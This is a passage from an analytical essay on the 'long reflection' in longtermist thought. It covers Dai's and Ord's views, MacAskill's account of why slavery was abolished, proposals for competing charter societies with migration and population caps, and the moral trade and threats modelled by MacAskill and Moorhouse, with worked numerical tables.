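### Which has to come first

Dai puts the correction before existential security because he thinks a process led by flawed people can fail even without outside danger. They might stop too early, or enter a "basin of attraction", where different starting points lead to the same wrong end point. Either outcome could permanently destroy humanity's potential, so by Dai's standard a civilisation that had dealt with every threat from weapons and disease would still be insecure.

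Ord replies that traps will close slowly enough for people to avoid them. This seems reasonable for a would-be dictatorship, whose opponents will raise the alarm. It is less reassuring about a basin of attraction, because each step further in might feel like moral progress to the people taking it.

Dai's ordering also has a difficulty, because uncorrected people would have to create and maintain the protections he wants. These would preserve the environment in which people have improved and deny everyone the power to derail that improvement permanently. The commenter who disputed his list thought the real bottleneck was large-scale coordination, a problem Dai mentions but sets aside. The correction also has no obvious end point. One reader asked how anybody would know when humans were safe, suspected the answer was "never", and called that a non-starter.

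Ord and Dai still agree that people should wait before making major irreversible decisions, and neither proposes a central authority over moral thought. Dai was surprised by how much they agreed, because *The Precipice* had seemed to him much more optimistic. Ord explained that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote it. Both also base their hopes on the past. Dai says humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long time, and he hopes this progress can snowball.

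One commenter saw nothing mysterious about past moral gains. In his view, machines made it cheap to do without slaves, and television made it rewarding for prominent people to look kind. He took the treatment of farm animals as evidence that people's underlying values had changed little. If he is right, these gains might disappear when the incentives change, which might remove the best reason for trusting an unplanned process.

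### The abolition of slavery as a test

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill examines the abolition of slavery, the most favourable case for unplanned progress. Slavery was normal in much of the world for most of recorded history, and now no country permits it. He asks whether abolition was bound to happen once people thought of it, like the use of electricity, or was more like the wearing of neckties, which spread nearly everywhere but could easily not have.

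MacAskill first rejects the view, proposed by the historian Eric Williams in 1944, that slavery ended because it stopped being profitable. Seymour Drescher challenged this view in 1977 with evidence that slavery was still very profitable when Britain turned against it. British colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined. After abolition, the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half, and the government paid slave owners £20 million, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Britain also spent almost 2% of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867 on suppressing the slave trade. MacAskill reports that several leading historians, including Drescher, broadly agreed that few scholars still accept the economic explanation.

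Mechanisation might have ended slavery later, but MacAskill doubts that it would have done so completely. Machines came late to cotton and sugarcane harvesting, and many enslaved people worked as domestic servants or were sexually exploited, roles that mechanisation did not threaten. He also finds no steady moral trend. Serfdom intensified in parts of Eastern Europe after the Black Death. Chinese rulers repeatedly restricted slavery, but it returned under new dynasties. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, long after most Europeans had come to regard slavery as barbaric.

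That leaves moral and political change, on which the historians MacAskill cites differ. David Eltis holds that liberal ideas about equal rights made abolition very likely, because people who believed in liberty but owned slaves faced pressure to be consistent. Manisha Sinha warns that Enlightenment thought also contained elements that justified slavery. (Dai cites the Age of Reason and the Enlightenment as examples of overconfidence.) MacAskill adds that societies can live with such inconsistencies for a very long time, as liberal countries have with conscription and forced prison labour.

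Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian on whom MacAskill relies most, argues in *Moral Capital* that organised antislavery in Britain was a historical accident. The American Revolution made slavery a political issue because patriots and loyal Britons accused each other of responsibility for it. If America had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger and the government more reluctant to provoke it. Michael Taylor similarly thinks the 1833 act that freed most people enslaved in British colonies could have taken decades longer. MacAskill concludes that both Eltis's and Brown's views have merit and that people should be open to the idea that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could have gone otherwise.

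According to Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery wasn't inevitable. He notes that only half of Williams's thesis collapsed, while the other half, about the rise of free-market ideology after American independence, lasted longer and kept historians interested in how wider social changes helped abolition. He also distinguishes two kinds of contingency, with Brown emphasising the unusual moment and MacAskill the choices that activists made in it.

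On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown told Wiblin that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", though he stressed that nobody can prove or disprove the claim. He is more guarded in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, where he denies that abolition was a natural part of modernisation but says he isn't calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. That is a large difference for a historian, but a small one compared with the thousands of years Ord has in mind.

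In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer defends a version of the view that moral progress is inevitable. He argues that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement when people match them with the right institutions, so his theory gives less support to someone who wants no structure at all. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects to MacAskill's history of abolition. MacAskill dwells on the Quaker activist Benjamin Lay and does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. Schliesser thinks this presents abolition as the result of moral persuasion and leaves out revolt, war and payments to slave owners. He also points to the early Stoics, who arguably opposed slavery, and to cultures that never practised it.

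MacAskill anticipates part of this. He says a full account would need its own book, and that he concentrates on British campaigners because it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it, whereas enslaved people's reasons for resisting are obvious. That justifies his focus for explaining why the British changed their minds, but less so for explaining what ended slavery. Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, but Haiti looks like an exception, since enslaved people there overthrew the system before Britain had banned even the slave trade.

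### What abolition implies for Ord

If economic growth had made slavery obsolete, Ord could be confident about the result but would have less reason to value moral debate. On Eltis's view, Ord's informal process looks sound as long as people stay free to argue and organise. If Brown is right, a long and free debate can leave a great wrong in place until unusual circumstances give powerful people a reason to act. If Schliesser is right about the importance of force, a peaceful period of reflection might lack one of the means people have used to correct the worst injustices.

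Brown's evidence also suggests that the obstacle was often not a shortage of thought. He says that nearly every moral or religious system has described slavery as against nature in some form, yet people found ways to justify it and continued. This changed in Britain when opposing slavery became useful. Quakers used it to reinforce their identity, and the campaigner Thomas Clarkson hoped to make his name by it. Brown believes that all but one abolitionist had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much. This supports Dai's claim that status drives morality, though here status drove it in a good direction. It also supports the commenter who didn't want status rewards corrected away.

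The Quakers are also a good example for Ord. They had no fixed theology and no hierarchy able to silence dissenters, so, as Brown explains, a minority could persuade the rest that owning slaves was wrong. But they then made withdrawal from slavery a test of membership, and Britain later used treaties, bribes and its navy to impose abolition on other countries. An informal process can therefore involve a good deal of coercion.

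The optimist's best reply to Brown is that a rare event becomes likely over a long enough period. In its notes on the interview, 80,000 Hours treats the fact that a persistent campaign to ban slavery arose only once in history as a big clue that abolition was contingent. If, for illustration, such a campaign arose on average once every 3,000 years, the chance of at least one would be about 15% over 500 years but about 96% over 10,000. On these numbers, a few centuries would probably be too short, while Ord's thousands of years would make success quite likely.

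But this assumes that societies keep what they gain. If they lost each gain after 1,000 years on average and then waited 3,000 for the next campaign, they would be free of slavery only a quarter of the time, however long they reflected. Removing traps wouldn't help, because neither condition is permanent. Ord's claim therefore also requires that good changes last longer than bad ones. History offers some support for this, since nobody now campaigns to restore slavery, but the record is short and covers mostly a single wave of reform. Societies can make gains more durable through constitutions, treaties and education, but these also make it harder for later people to change course, which is what the reflection was supposed to avoid.

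Another difficulty is that people judge past changes by present values, so a society whose morality had merely drifted would also look back and see progress. Abolition is stronger evidence of progress than most changes, because enslaved people resisted throughout history and did not need modern values to know that something was wrong. It is much less clear that three thousand years of debate have improved people's judgement about questions where no victim can object, such as how a civilisation should use a galaxy.

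### The Hasty Reflection

Ord and Dai both expect a slow process. *An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a "Hasty Reflection"*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes beginning deliberately and soon. The writer finds the long reflection desirable but sees a tension in it. Humanity is supposed to delay risky and irreversible decisions until the reflection has produced a consensus, but also to delay the reflection until humanity has reached existential security. Yet most things, the post argues, happen through economic or political necessity, which is very hard to influence. Starting too late would leave people with no consensus to offer when the decisions arrive, and flawed arrangements may become permanent, while starting too early would take money and talent away from making humanity safe. The writer concludes that there must be a best compromise.

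The deadline in this proposal is the settlement of other star systems, which the writer thinks could begin within the next millennium or even a few centuries. Conversation would then be much slower, since a question to settlers around the nearest star and their reply would take more than eight years even at the speed of light. The writer therefore wants humanity to solve ethics and coordination first, which might take more than a millennium, and considers the work urgent, though probably less so than AI safety.

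Many organisations would share the task. Some would improve incentives in universities, while others would give researchers an alternative to academia through prizes and impact markets, where funders pay for good results after the fact. Others would improve public reasoning or build coalitions with political parties and the media. One group would study faster-than-light communication, in case it could allow more time. The writer sees parts of effective altruism as an early form of this network.

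The proposal removes the awkward wait for security, although Ord's informal account had already removed much of it, since people are already debating morality and needn't stop. What the proposal adds is money, organisation and a deadline. It is also less decentralised than it first appears, because some of the organisations would set strategy and coordinate the rest, and the whole network would aim at one solution that humanity would "resiliently install" throughout its civilisation before the settlers left. Critics who fear a final answer would find this more alarming than Ord's version. Dai's concern about overconfidence also applies, because people working to a deadline have a strong reason to decide that they have finished.

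## Many societies trying different ways of living

In the Hasty Reflection, a network of organisations would reach an answer through argument. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also wants people to learn by living in different ways and comparing the results. His ideal is still a long reflection, but he also describes a morally exploratory world, in which many different societies coexist under rules that make better moral views more likely to prevail over time. Each society would carry out part of the reflection by governing itself in its own way, so no one would have to run the whole process centrally.

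### The institutions MacAskill proposes

MacAskill observes that values often spread for reasons unrelated to merit. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical review published the day the book came out, MacAskill says a culture can gain ground by conquering others, attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment or having more children. Once it dominates, it tends to entrench itself. MacAskill denies that higher fertility or faster economic growth makes a society morally superior. He would rather have views win through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion that draws on them.

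MacAskill favours political experiments that increase cultural and intellectual diversity, so that people have something to compare. His main example is the charter city, a new settlement with its own laws. The economist Paul Romer had proposed such cities for poor countries. Sagar (2016) describes them as having institutions that favour growth and being open to willing newcomers. MacAskill drops the link to growth and imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist cities too, so that people can find out which arrangements work. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls this suggestion quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive.

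As Schliesser points out, the only real political experiment that MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's creation of special zones in China, and MacAskill does not mention the Tiananmen massacre. The example is awkward because an authoritarian government ran the experiment and judged its success while limiting what citizens could say about it.

MacAskill's other rules are supposed to prevent that. He wants forms of free speech that let better ideas spread, and "fairly free" migration, because when people leave one society for another, that is at least some evidence that the second is better for them. Societies should discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power. No culture should become strong enough to conquer the rest, and preventing this might require international norms or laws against any country becoming too populous. A sympathetic account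 in Prospect describes these commitments as meta-values, broad principles that help a society improve morally. People can hold them without committing fully to one political, sexual or religious morality.

### What trial adds to argument

Suppose one city requires adults to look after their ageing parents, while another raises taxes and pays professional carers. After forty years, outsiders can compare how lonely old people are in each city, how exhausted the carers are and how many young adults leave. Philosophers can argue about what those facts mean, and other cities can copy whichever system looks better or try a third. Each city makes a limited commitment and learns from the others' mistakes, so nobody has to settle the question for humanity in advance.

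A commenter on Dai's post expressed doubt about relying on reflection alone. Having many societies try different ways of living addresses this doubt, because the evidence comes from people who have lived in the circumstances being judged.

Watching how these societies fare gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would. People who move to an anarchist city are those most likely to enjoy anarchism, so we can't infer much from their contentment about how it would suit everyone else. Results also depend on location. Shenzhen, the best known of Deng's zones, lies next to Hong Kong, and a city with the same laws in a remote province might have failed. In a reflection lasting centuries, organisers would have time to reduce these problems by setting up several cities with the same rules in different places and waiting for a second generation, whose members did not choose to live there.

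Trials also can't settle what counts as success. An environmentalist city might be poorer than its Marxist neighbour but have more wild species, and someone would still have to judge how much the species matter. And a city can't learn from experience whether it is good to fill a galaxy with happy people, the kind of question that made MacAskill want a long reflection. Trials help much more with questions about how people should live together than with questions about what to do with the universe.

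Where people move is useful but imperfect evidence of which societies they prefer. In *Free to Move*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people make better-informed choices when deciding where to live than when voting. According to the Federalist Society's *Book Review*, he reasons that voters have little incentive to learn about the issues because a single vote almost never changes the result, whereas a person choosing where to live gets what she chooses. But according to *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy*, moving to another country is a huge practical and cultural burden even for the wealthy, and the poor need it most. Sagar cites a survey finding that 640 million adults would like to migrate, mainly to North America and Western Europe. Most of them stay where they are, so actual migration reflects people's ability to leave as much as their desire to.

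The deeper weakness is that migration reflects only the judgement of people who are free to move. In the eighteenth century, free Europeans crossed the Atlantic to settle in colonies that held large numbers of enslaved people. Counting arrivals would have made those colonies look successful. Enslaved people could not choose where to live, and neither can farm animals or future generations, so migration can miss the very wrongs that a long reflection is supposed to discover.

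### Two forerunners

MacAskill cites John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different "experiments of living" as long as they do not injure others. Mill thought that human knowledge is imperfect and that people learn what a way of life is worth by trying it. But he wrote chiefly about individuals, who accept the risks of their own choices. In MacAskill's world, whole societies experiment, including children and dissenters who never agreed to take part. A failed charter city may harm thousands of people who were born there, while an eccentric who ruins her life harms mainly herself. Mill's argument for leaving people alone therefore doesn't apply directly to cities, and the right to leave becomes much more important.

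The philosopher Robert Nozick made that right central in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that because people's ideals conflict, no single community can be best for everyone. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* explains, he therefore looked for a framework within which many forms of society could coexist. His model starts with voluntary association, which Essential Scholars (2023), a guide to his thought, compares to joining a gym. A member would prefer lower fees, but she stays as long as membership is worth more to her than it costs. Nozick then imagined people choosing between whole worlds in this way, and called a world stable if none of its members would rather live in any other. The nearest real equivalent is a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them to form their own communities. The Internet Encyclopedia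 of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes the result as a constellation of communities that together make a sort of utopia.

Nozick also thought this framework would help people learn. The magazine Le Regard Libre reports that he expected a society to discover better ways of living by trial and error, never by decree, and links this view to Mill. Nozick and MacAskill therefore both see experiments as useful, but they differ over a community that grows very large because people freely join it. Nozick's state would have no grounds to stop it, since nobody has used force or fraud. MacAskill might stop it, because a society that outgrows all the others could end the experiment.

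### Whether to shape the competition

MacAskill wants people to structure the world so that "cultural evolution guides us towards morally better views and societies". Ord, as he told Dai, would leave the debate informal, because he fears that formal structures could leave humanity stuck. But Ord would presumably agree with MacAskill on a rule against permanent conquest by one power, since he wants to remove traps and such a conquest is a trap. They are more likely to disagree about rules for peaceful competition, such as limits on population, where the designer has to decide which kinds of success should count.

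MacAskill argues that rules are needed because "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible". He thinks that without intervention, the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their rivals will eventually suppress the rest. He accepts that preventing this means locking in a few institutions. His main historical example comes from ancient China. In the centuries before 221 BC, while rival states fought for control, thinkers developed competing philosophies that historians call the Hundred Schools of Thought. Then the state of Qin defeated its rivals, burned books and executed scholars. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* correct some popular exaggerations. Few of the schools were organised as schools, for example, and the Qin did not wipe out Confucian thought. Confucians later gained control of public life under the Han dynasty. On the account MacAskill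 follows, this happened more than a century after the burning, so their rise depended on long manoeuvring at court as well as on conquest.

Some participants in that debate wanted it to end. The notes quote a Mohist text that blames the disorder of early human life on everyone following their own idea of what was right, and proposes an emperor who decides for all. Ord similarly writes in *The Precipice*, also quoted in the notes, that even "reasonable normative views often recommend that they be locked in" because a tempting rival might otherwise take over. This is a serious problem for an informal process, since it can't rely on goodwill to keep the debate open if sincere people with reasonable views have a motive to close it.

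The Chinese case also supports Hanson, though. Diversity survived while no state could defeat the others, and the first central power strong enough to end it did so. Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. One power could take over and impose its values, or competition could gradually favour the fittest values. He accuses MacAskill of guarding against competition by creating the kind of central power that makes a takeover possible, and of not considering this risk. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulators, or worldwide mobs, than under competition alone.

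Hanson endorses MacAskill's call for more of these experiments, but doubts that expert deliberation has ever done much to change values. *Moral Teleology* offers MacAskill some support here, since Sauer argues that cultural evolution can explain the origins of modern moral improvements. But anyone who agrees with Sauer that progress depends on the right institutions should also worry about the wrong ones. The argument for rules is strongest for a ban on conquest, which several powers could uphold by jointly opposing any aggressor, and weakest for rules that need one authority to judge which peaceful society is winning unfairly.

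Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill and the movement around him presume to act in part as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent, and that sincere good intentions won't remove the suspicion this causes. He adds that wanting many values to survive is different from accepting people whose moral disagreement is deep and permanent, including those who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk. A strict religious town that wants no part in any exploration illustrates the difference. Nozick's framework has room for the town, provided its members can leave. In MacAskill's world, the town's status depends on whether its schools count as brainwashing, and someone would have to rule on that.

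### The charge of stagnation

The 2022 EA Forum post that pictures the long reflection as a great stagnation responds directly to these proposals. Its general claim, that people reason worse when they lose contact with practical necessity, also applies to the minimal version. The post adds an argument about how ideas spread to its case against a world of competing societies.

The argument borrows from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who compared ideas to genes that copy themselves from mind to mind. Some ideas spread because they help their holders survive and prosper. Others spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, unite a group behind a demand for resources, or make doubting them shameful. War, commerce and population growth have tended to favour the first kind. The critic expects the long reflection to have little war, limits on population and no settlement of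 space. People would still choose some ideas by careful reasoning, which the critic welcomes, but ideas that spread by appealing to human weaknesses would face much less of the competition that now holds them back.

As evidence, the critic compares universities with businesses. In the critic's view, "woke" ideas took deeper hold in universities, where careers depend on the opinion of colleagues, than in firms, which lose money when they misjudge the world. This is a single contested observation, and firms can also profit from falsehoods. Tobacco companies made money for decades while disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Sales depend on what people will buy, which is often different from what is true. The critic also cites Japan during its centuries of near isolation, which as far as the critic knows produced no great advance. But Japan's isolation differs from an exploratory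 world, which depends on open borders.

A more convincing objection is that MacAskill's rule against lying and brainwashing would not stop researchers from rerunning an analysis until it gives the expected result, or from avoiding a line of thought that might bring social punishment, since neither requires lying. The best reply is that a taboo in one society may not exist in another, so outsiders can publish what insiders won't. But this works only while societies differ, and if one set of fashionable opinions spreads through a connected world, no outsiders will remain to correct it.

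The critic also predicts that life without growth would corrupt moral debate. Growth lets most people become better off without taking anything from others. Without it, one person's gain is another's loss, so people would fight over shares, and each side would look for moral arguments that it deserves more.

MacAskill can reply that he never proposed an end to growth. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that the book rejects "no-growthism" as unsustainable. The book treats technological stagnation as one of the largest sources of extinction risk, and compares humanity to a climber on a cliff who will tire and fall if she stops before the top. The critic admits to reading the halt into the proposal, so the prediction about zero-sum politics applies only if the proposal is misused.

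The climber comparison only partly answers the worry. It explains why people should not stop on the way up, but the long reflection is supposed to begin at the top, after humanity has made itself safe, and the comparison gives no reason to keep growing then. Defenders need a separate reason, and MacAskill could, consistently with his scheme, adopt the critic's argument that growth helps keep moral debate honest.

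One participant in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defended static societies, arguing that people seem well suited to them. Most of human history was extremely static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, and large political movements already aim to slow or reverse change. This is a good answer to the worry that people could not bear a static world, but it doesn't address the critic's main concern, because people also bore slavery for most of the same period.

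The strength of the argument about ideas depends on which tests MacAskill's rules would remove. A charter city that can't feed itself or keep its residents would still fail, and its failure would still expose bad ideas about economics. Military tests would mostly disappear. War rewarded an accurate understanding of the physical world, but it also rewarded conquest and slavery, and few people would want it back as a guide to ethics. The critic anticipates this objection and answers that practical problems train general habits, such as following a chain of logic, which people can then use in moral philosophy. That seems right, and engineering and commerce can train the same habits without war. A commenter on the post was less sure of competition's effect, since without it people might reflect more purely or might drift towards extreme values they could never live by.

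### When migration rewards the wrong society

The critic's objection to migration as evidence applies even if growth never halts. One society might be pleasant because it lives off others. The critic imagines a society with a high birth rate whose grown children keep moving to a slightly happier society that has no children. Judged by migration, the childless society would look better, though it couldn't exist without the other.

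In an invented example of how this happens, each adult in both societies produces 100 units over a working life. The fertile society has 40 million adults, who raise 50 million children in each generation. When the children grow up, 40 million replace their parents and 10 million leave for the childless society, where they replace its 10 million adults.

| | Fertile society | Childless society |
|---|---|---|
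| Adults | 40 million | 10 million |
| Children raised per generation | 50 million | 0 |
| Net migration per generation | 10 million leave | 10 million arrive |
| Output per adult | 100 | 100 |
| Spending on children, per adult | 20 | 0 |
| Left for each adult | 80 | 100 |

Adults in the childless society have 25% more to spend, which could easily make them slightly happier, and all migrants move there. But if everyone moved there, there would be no next generation.

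The fertile society spends 800 million units raising 50 million children, or 16 per child. If the childless society repaid that cost for the 10 million people it receives, each of its adults would give up 16 units and have 84 left. The fertile society would recover 160 million units, and each of its adults would also have 84. On these figures, the childless society's whole advantage comes from not paying to raise the people it receives.

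The example suggests that before people treat migration as evidence, they could ask whether a society could keep going if the others copied it, and whether it compensates others for what it takes. But that requires somebody to track what societies owe each other for education, defence, research and pollution, and the societies will dispute the figures. Dependence isn't always parasitic either. Early modern London had more deaths than births and relied on newcomers from the countryside, but it offered them trade, learning and opportunities they lacked at home. The childless society might likewise give its neighbour music or medicine in return. The objection therefore limits what a count of migrants can prove, so migration has to be one kind of evidence among several. MacAskill claimed only that migration gives "at least some evidence" about which society is better for those who move.

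### Limits on population

MacAskill's suggested cap on population would also interfere with the evidence that he wants migration to provide. If a cap held the childless society at 10 million adults, the society would admit 10 million newcomers each generation whether 10 million or 30 million people wanted to come. Observers could no longer tell from the number of arrivals how attractive it was. The critic adds that people might rush to a popular country before its cap took effect, and that a government could hardly keep births from pushing the population over the cap without committing atrocities.

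Observers could count applicants instead, but applying takes little effort and is weaker evidence of preference than moving. They could require a deposit, but then the rich would have more influence. A better reply is that a cap on one country need not stop its way of life from spreading. A popular city that is full could found another under the same laws, and observers could count such cities to gauge how many people preferred those laws. This reply considerably weakens the critic's objection, but if the new cities remained allies, together they might become as dangerous as one large country. The critic assumes that any cap would have to cover close allies, which would restrict the spread of successful ideas as well as the growth of successful states.

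The critic thinks that the United States and its closest allies might already be able to conquer the world, so a reflection that started tomorrow might require them to stop immigration and perhaps deport people. MacAskill is more tentative, saying only that such laws could potentially be necessary. Population is a poor measure of the danger of conquest. India and China each have about 1.4 billion people, roughly four times as many as the United States, so a uniform population cap would restrict them long before it restricted the United States. Limits on arms or annexation would address conquest more directly and preserve the evidence that migration provides.

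MacAskill defends the cap by comparing it to antitrust law, which he describes as preventing any one company from dominating a market. The critic replies that American and European law allow a company to hold a monopoly it won with a better product. They forbid certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly and some kinds of conduct by companies that already dominate. If the comparison holds, people should stop a society from growing through slavery or conquest but accept growth through births and voluntary migration, which is close to Nozick's position.

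The critic is right about companies that grow by themselves, but antitrust law also lets regulators block a merger that would create too dominant a firm, even when neither company has behaved badly. The equivalent for societies would be a limit on unions and annexations between states. MacAskill could also argue that the stakes differ, because customers can leave a monopoly later, while the victims of a world conqueror may never get another chance. That is a reason to act earlier against societies than against firms, but it doesn't show that the number of people who choose to live somewhere is the right thing to limit.

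## Groups that reflect separately, then divide resources and trade

The societies in MacAskill's exploratory world still share an aim, because he wants better moral views to prevail there eventually. In another version of the long reflection, which has no shared aim, groups decide separately what is valuable, divide the resources of the universe among themselves, and trade whenever both sides think the trade makes things better.

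MacAskill sketched this version in his 2018 interview with Perry, in a passage that MichaelA quotes. He imagined dividing the universe "into ten billionths", one for each person alive, and then letting people trade. He guessed that each share might hold a thousand galaxies, assuming there are ten trillion. Ord's later figure of 20 billion galaxies within reach would leave about two per person, still more than anyone could use for their own comfort. MacAskill expected "a pretty good outcome", though he wasn't sure that people could enforce the shares far into the future.

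The proposal answers the charge of finality because no one imposes a single answer over everyone else's objections. But MacAskill worried that if there is a correct moral view, many people might miss it and use their galaxies poorly. He hoped that extremely well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, and said that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there was any fact of the matter. His reassurance leaves out the possibility that a correct view exists and most people never accept it or act on it.

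### Why most people may not converge

In 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse took up that possibility in *Convergence and Compromise*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They think it unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, even if nothing such as an early lock-in stood in the way.

Present agreement is weak evidence for convergence. As MacAskill told Perry, moral theories that agree today may diverge once technology is almost unlimited. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after the American government had pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

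People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge much more as they continue. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. In a footnote, the essay models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave them ten times further apart. But the model leaves out any force that pulls people towards the truth, and whether there is one is the point in dispute.

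The main argument against expecting people to converge on the same values applies whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn it and remain unmoved, or avoid learning it in case it moved them, much as someone avoids a lecture on how much she ought to give to charity. If there are no such truths, the best a person can do is follow the values she would hold after reflecting in the way she prefers. People who start from different intuitions and reflect by different methods then have little reason to reach the same values. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, and on what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently.

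Better advice and greater wealth might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would be enough. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. They might be expected to spend most of their money on others, because a person's selfish wants are usually easier to satisfy than her altruistic ones. An owner of two galaxies would be far richer, but her selfish wants could grow too, for example if she wanted ever more shrines to herself.

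### How moral trade works

They doubt that most people will reach the correct view and use most of their resources to act on it, but they find it more realistic that some will, perhaps as few as one in a million (about 8,000 people today). Trade might then achieve much of what agreement would have.

Ord's *Moral Trade* introduced the term "moral trade". An ordinary trade makes each party better off, whereas a moral trade leaves each party thinking that the world is a better place or that it has better met its moral obligations. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer littering.

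The gains from trade could be enormous on a cosmic scale. Suppose most people would be content with a happy, free and varied society, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also trade because they differ in which places they prefer, how much they care about having things soon, or their attitude to risk.

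Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. The two groups might build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which the essay calls a hybrid good.

Suppose two groups hold 100 planets each. A planet run entirely to a group's own ideal is worth 1 to that group and nothing to the other, while a planet with a mixed society is worth 0.8 to each. If the groups stay separate, each gets 100. If they mix all 200 planets, each gets 200 × 0.8 = 160, even though neither has persuaded the other. When the groups hold equal numbers of planets, complete mixing is better for both than separation if each values a mixed planet at more than half of an ideal one.

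Unequal groups can also gain, but they need a different deal. If the bliss group held 180 planets and the wisdom group 20, mixing everything would reduce what the bliss group gets from 180 to 160, so it would refuse. Suppose instead that the wisdom group contributes all 20 planets to a mixed society and the bliss group contributes 40. The bliss group then gets 140 + 60 × 0.8 = 188, and the wisdom group gets 48 instead of 20.

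Similar groups may gain less from trading with each other. For example, two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god can't build a hybrid that satisfies both. Either might gain more from trading with environmentalists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space widely, so the parties would trade claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. They expect superintelligent AI to make such deals much easier by enforcing contracts and finding bargains that people would overlook. This version is therefore hard to combine with Ord's minimal version, which would delay superintelligence, among other things.

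### How a threat undoes the gain

Groups that can trade can also make threats. Suppose the wisdom group considers a planet full of deluded people ten times as bad as an ideal planet is good, while the bliss group doesn't mind such planets. After the two groups have mixed all 200 planets, the bliss group threatens to turn ten of them into planets of delusion unless the wisdom group lets it remake 100 planets for bliss alone.

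| Outcome | Value to the bliss group | Value to the wisdom group |
|---|---|---|
| The groups keep apart | 100 | 100 |
| They mix all 200 planets | 160 | 160 |
| The wisdom group gives in | 180 | 80 |
| It refuses, and the bliss group carries out the threat | 152 | 52 |

The wisdom group gives in because it would get 80 by doing so and 52 by refusing. It ends up with less than the 100 it would have had without trade or threats, even though no planet of delusion ever exists. The bliss group would lose 8 by carrying out the threat, so the threat works only if the wisdom group believes it. A drawback of perfectly enforceable contracts is that a group might use the same technology to bind itself to a threat. Staying separate doesn't protect the wisdom group, because the bliss group could ruin ten of its own planets and cut the wisdom group from 100 to zero.

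In the essay collection *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates how much value the future would lose if people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the loss is only two percentage points. If they count a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good ones, which would make the loss 5 to 11 points.

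Even threats that nobody carries out do harm. People with the correct values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether groups would accept a law against such threats, and whether it would last. They say they haven't looked into threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

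### Which moral views trade can satisfy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. A future has exactly half that value if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

Whether trade leads to a mostly great future depends on which moral view is correct. On some views, value has a ceiling, so beyond a certain point extra good lives add almost nothing. On the main alternative, value is linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Some views with a ceiling subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, while others apply it only to the good and count the bad separately. The table gives the essay's conclusion about each view.

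| If the correct view is that value... | Mostly great future if threats take a small but meaningful share of resources? | If people prevent such threats? |
|---|---|---|
| has a ceiling, applied after subtracting bad from good, and bad things don't weigh very heavily | Likely | Yes |
| has a ceiling, applied after subtracting bad from good, and bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Yes |
| has a ceiling, and bad things count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Yes |
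| has no ceiling, and bad things don't weigh heavily | Uncertain | Probably not |
| has no ceiling, and bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Probably not |

Trade does little for linear views because people who hold them want nearly all resources put into the one form they consider most efficient. If a mixed planet were worth only 0.01 to each side, mixing all 200 would give each group a value of 2 instead of 100. A linear view might still do well if it were unusually compatible with what other people wanted, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this unlikely.

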